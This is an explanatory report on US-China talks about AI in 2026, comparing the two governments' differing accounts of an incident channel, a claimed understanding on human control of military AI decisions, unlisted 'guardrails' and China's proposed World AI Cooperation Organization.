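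Xi's visit to Washington in September had a more definite result, as both governments announced the channel for AI-related incidents. The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The channel could help if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's network and Beijing had to decide quickly whether it was under attack, but it does not limit what either country may build. Analysts quoted by CBS News valued the September talks mainly for setting up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

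The third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, lasted an hour and came three days after Washington published its rule on rented chips. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

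Bessent also described the agreement in two different ways in the same interview, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second version is narrower. If a commander approved an attack by 500 drones and software then chose each target, the attack would satisfy the second version because a human launched it, but not the first, because software chose the targets.

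The Chinese account was vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That could refer to weapons, but equally to chatbots or power grids. The foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

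Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails". Neither report lists them. Trump may have meant the military understanding, the September channel or rules still to be written.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | What outsiders could check |
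|---|---|---|---|
| Channel for AI incidents, September | Announced by the government | Announced by the government | Whether officials use it, if they disclose this |
| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent, in a television interview | Xi's general call for human control of AI | Very little |
| Guardrails, November | Trump, at a press conference | No specific mechanism | Nothing until somebody publishes them |

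Even a written promise about military decisions would be hard to verify. Satellite images of a data centre cannot show whether an officer approved a strike or how long she thought about it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Both armed forces also have reasons to automate more of their work. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. In September the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Liao supports clear limits because commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. But he says researchers have yet to work out concrete cases in which AI errors could start or escalate a war.

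Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States must stay ahead. He may be right that the agreement and competition can coexist. Neither country has to slow its AI development to promise that an attack will require human approval, and both would suffer if a software error started a war. Agreeing on the pace of development is much harder, because each government would have to give up something it values.

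### Global rules and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has proposed an international body to help countries cooperate on AI and agree on common rules. Premier Li Qiang suggested the World AI Cooperation Organization at the Shanghai conference in July 2025, with its headquarters likely to be in that city. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn, and he again called for shared rules and technical standards at the Shanghai conference in July 2026.

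Such a body could give poorer countries a say they lack when Washington and Beijing negotiate alone. It could also help China spread its own standards, especially if the United States stayed out, so Beijing gives up little by supporting it. An offer to let inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence that China is willing to accept limits.

At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, though he added that the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. A few days later he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The two statements are compatible if he accepts a deal with China but not rules that many countries write together. Countries that neither build frontier models nor belong to the talks would then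 have little influence over the models or the talks.

Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, so they will also need to address tariffs. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who was in Shenzhen for the summit, thinks both sides may prefer to start with something easier than AI and chips, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust.
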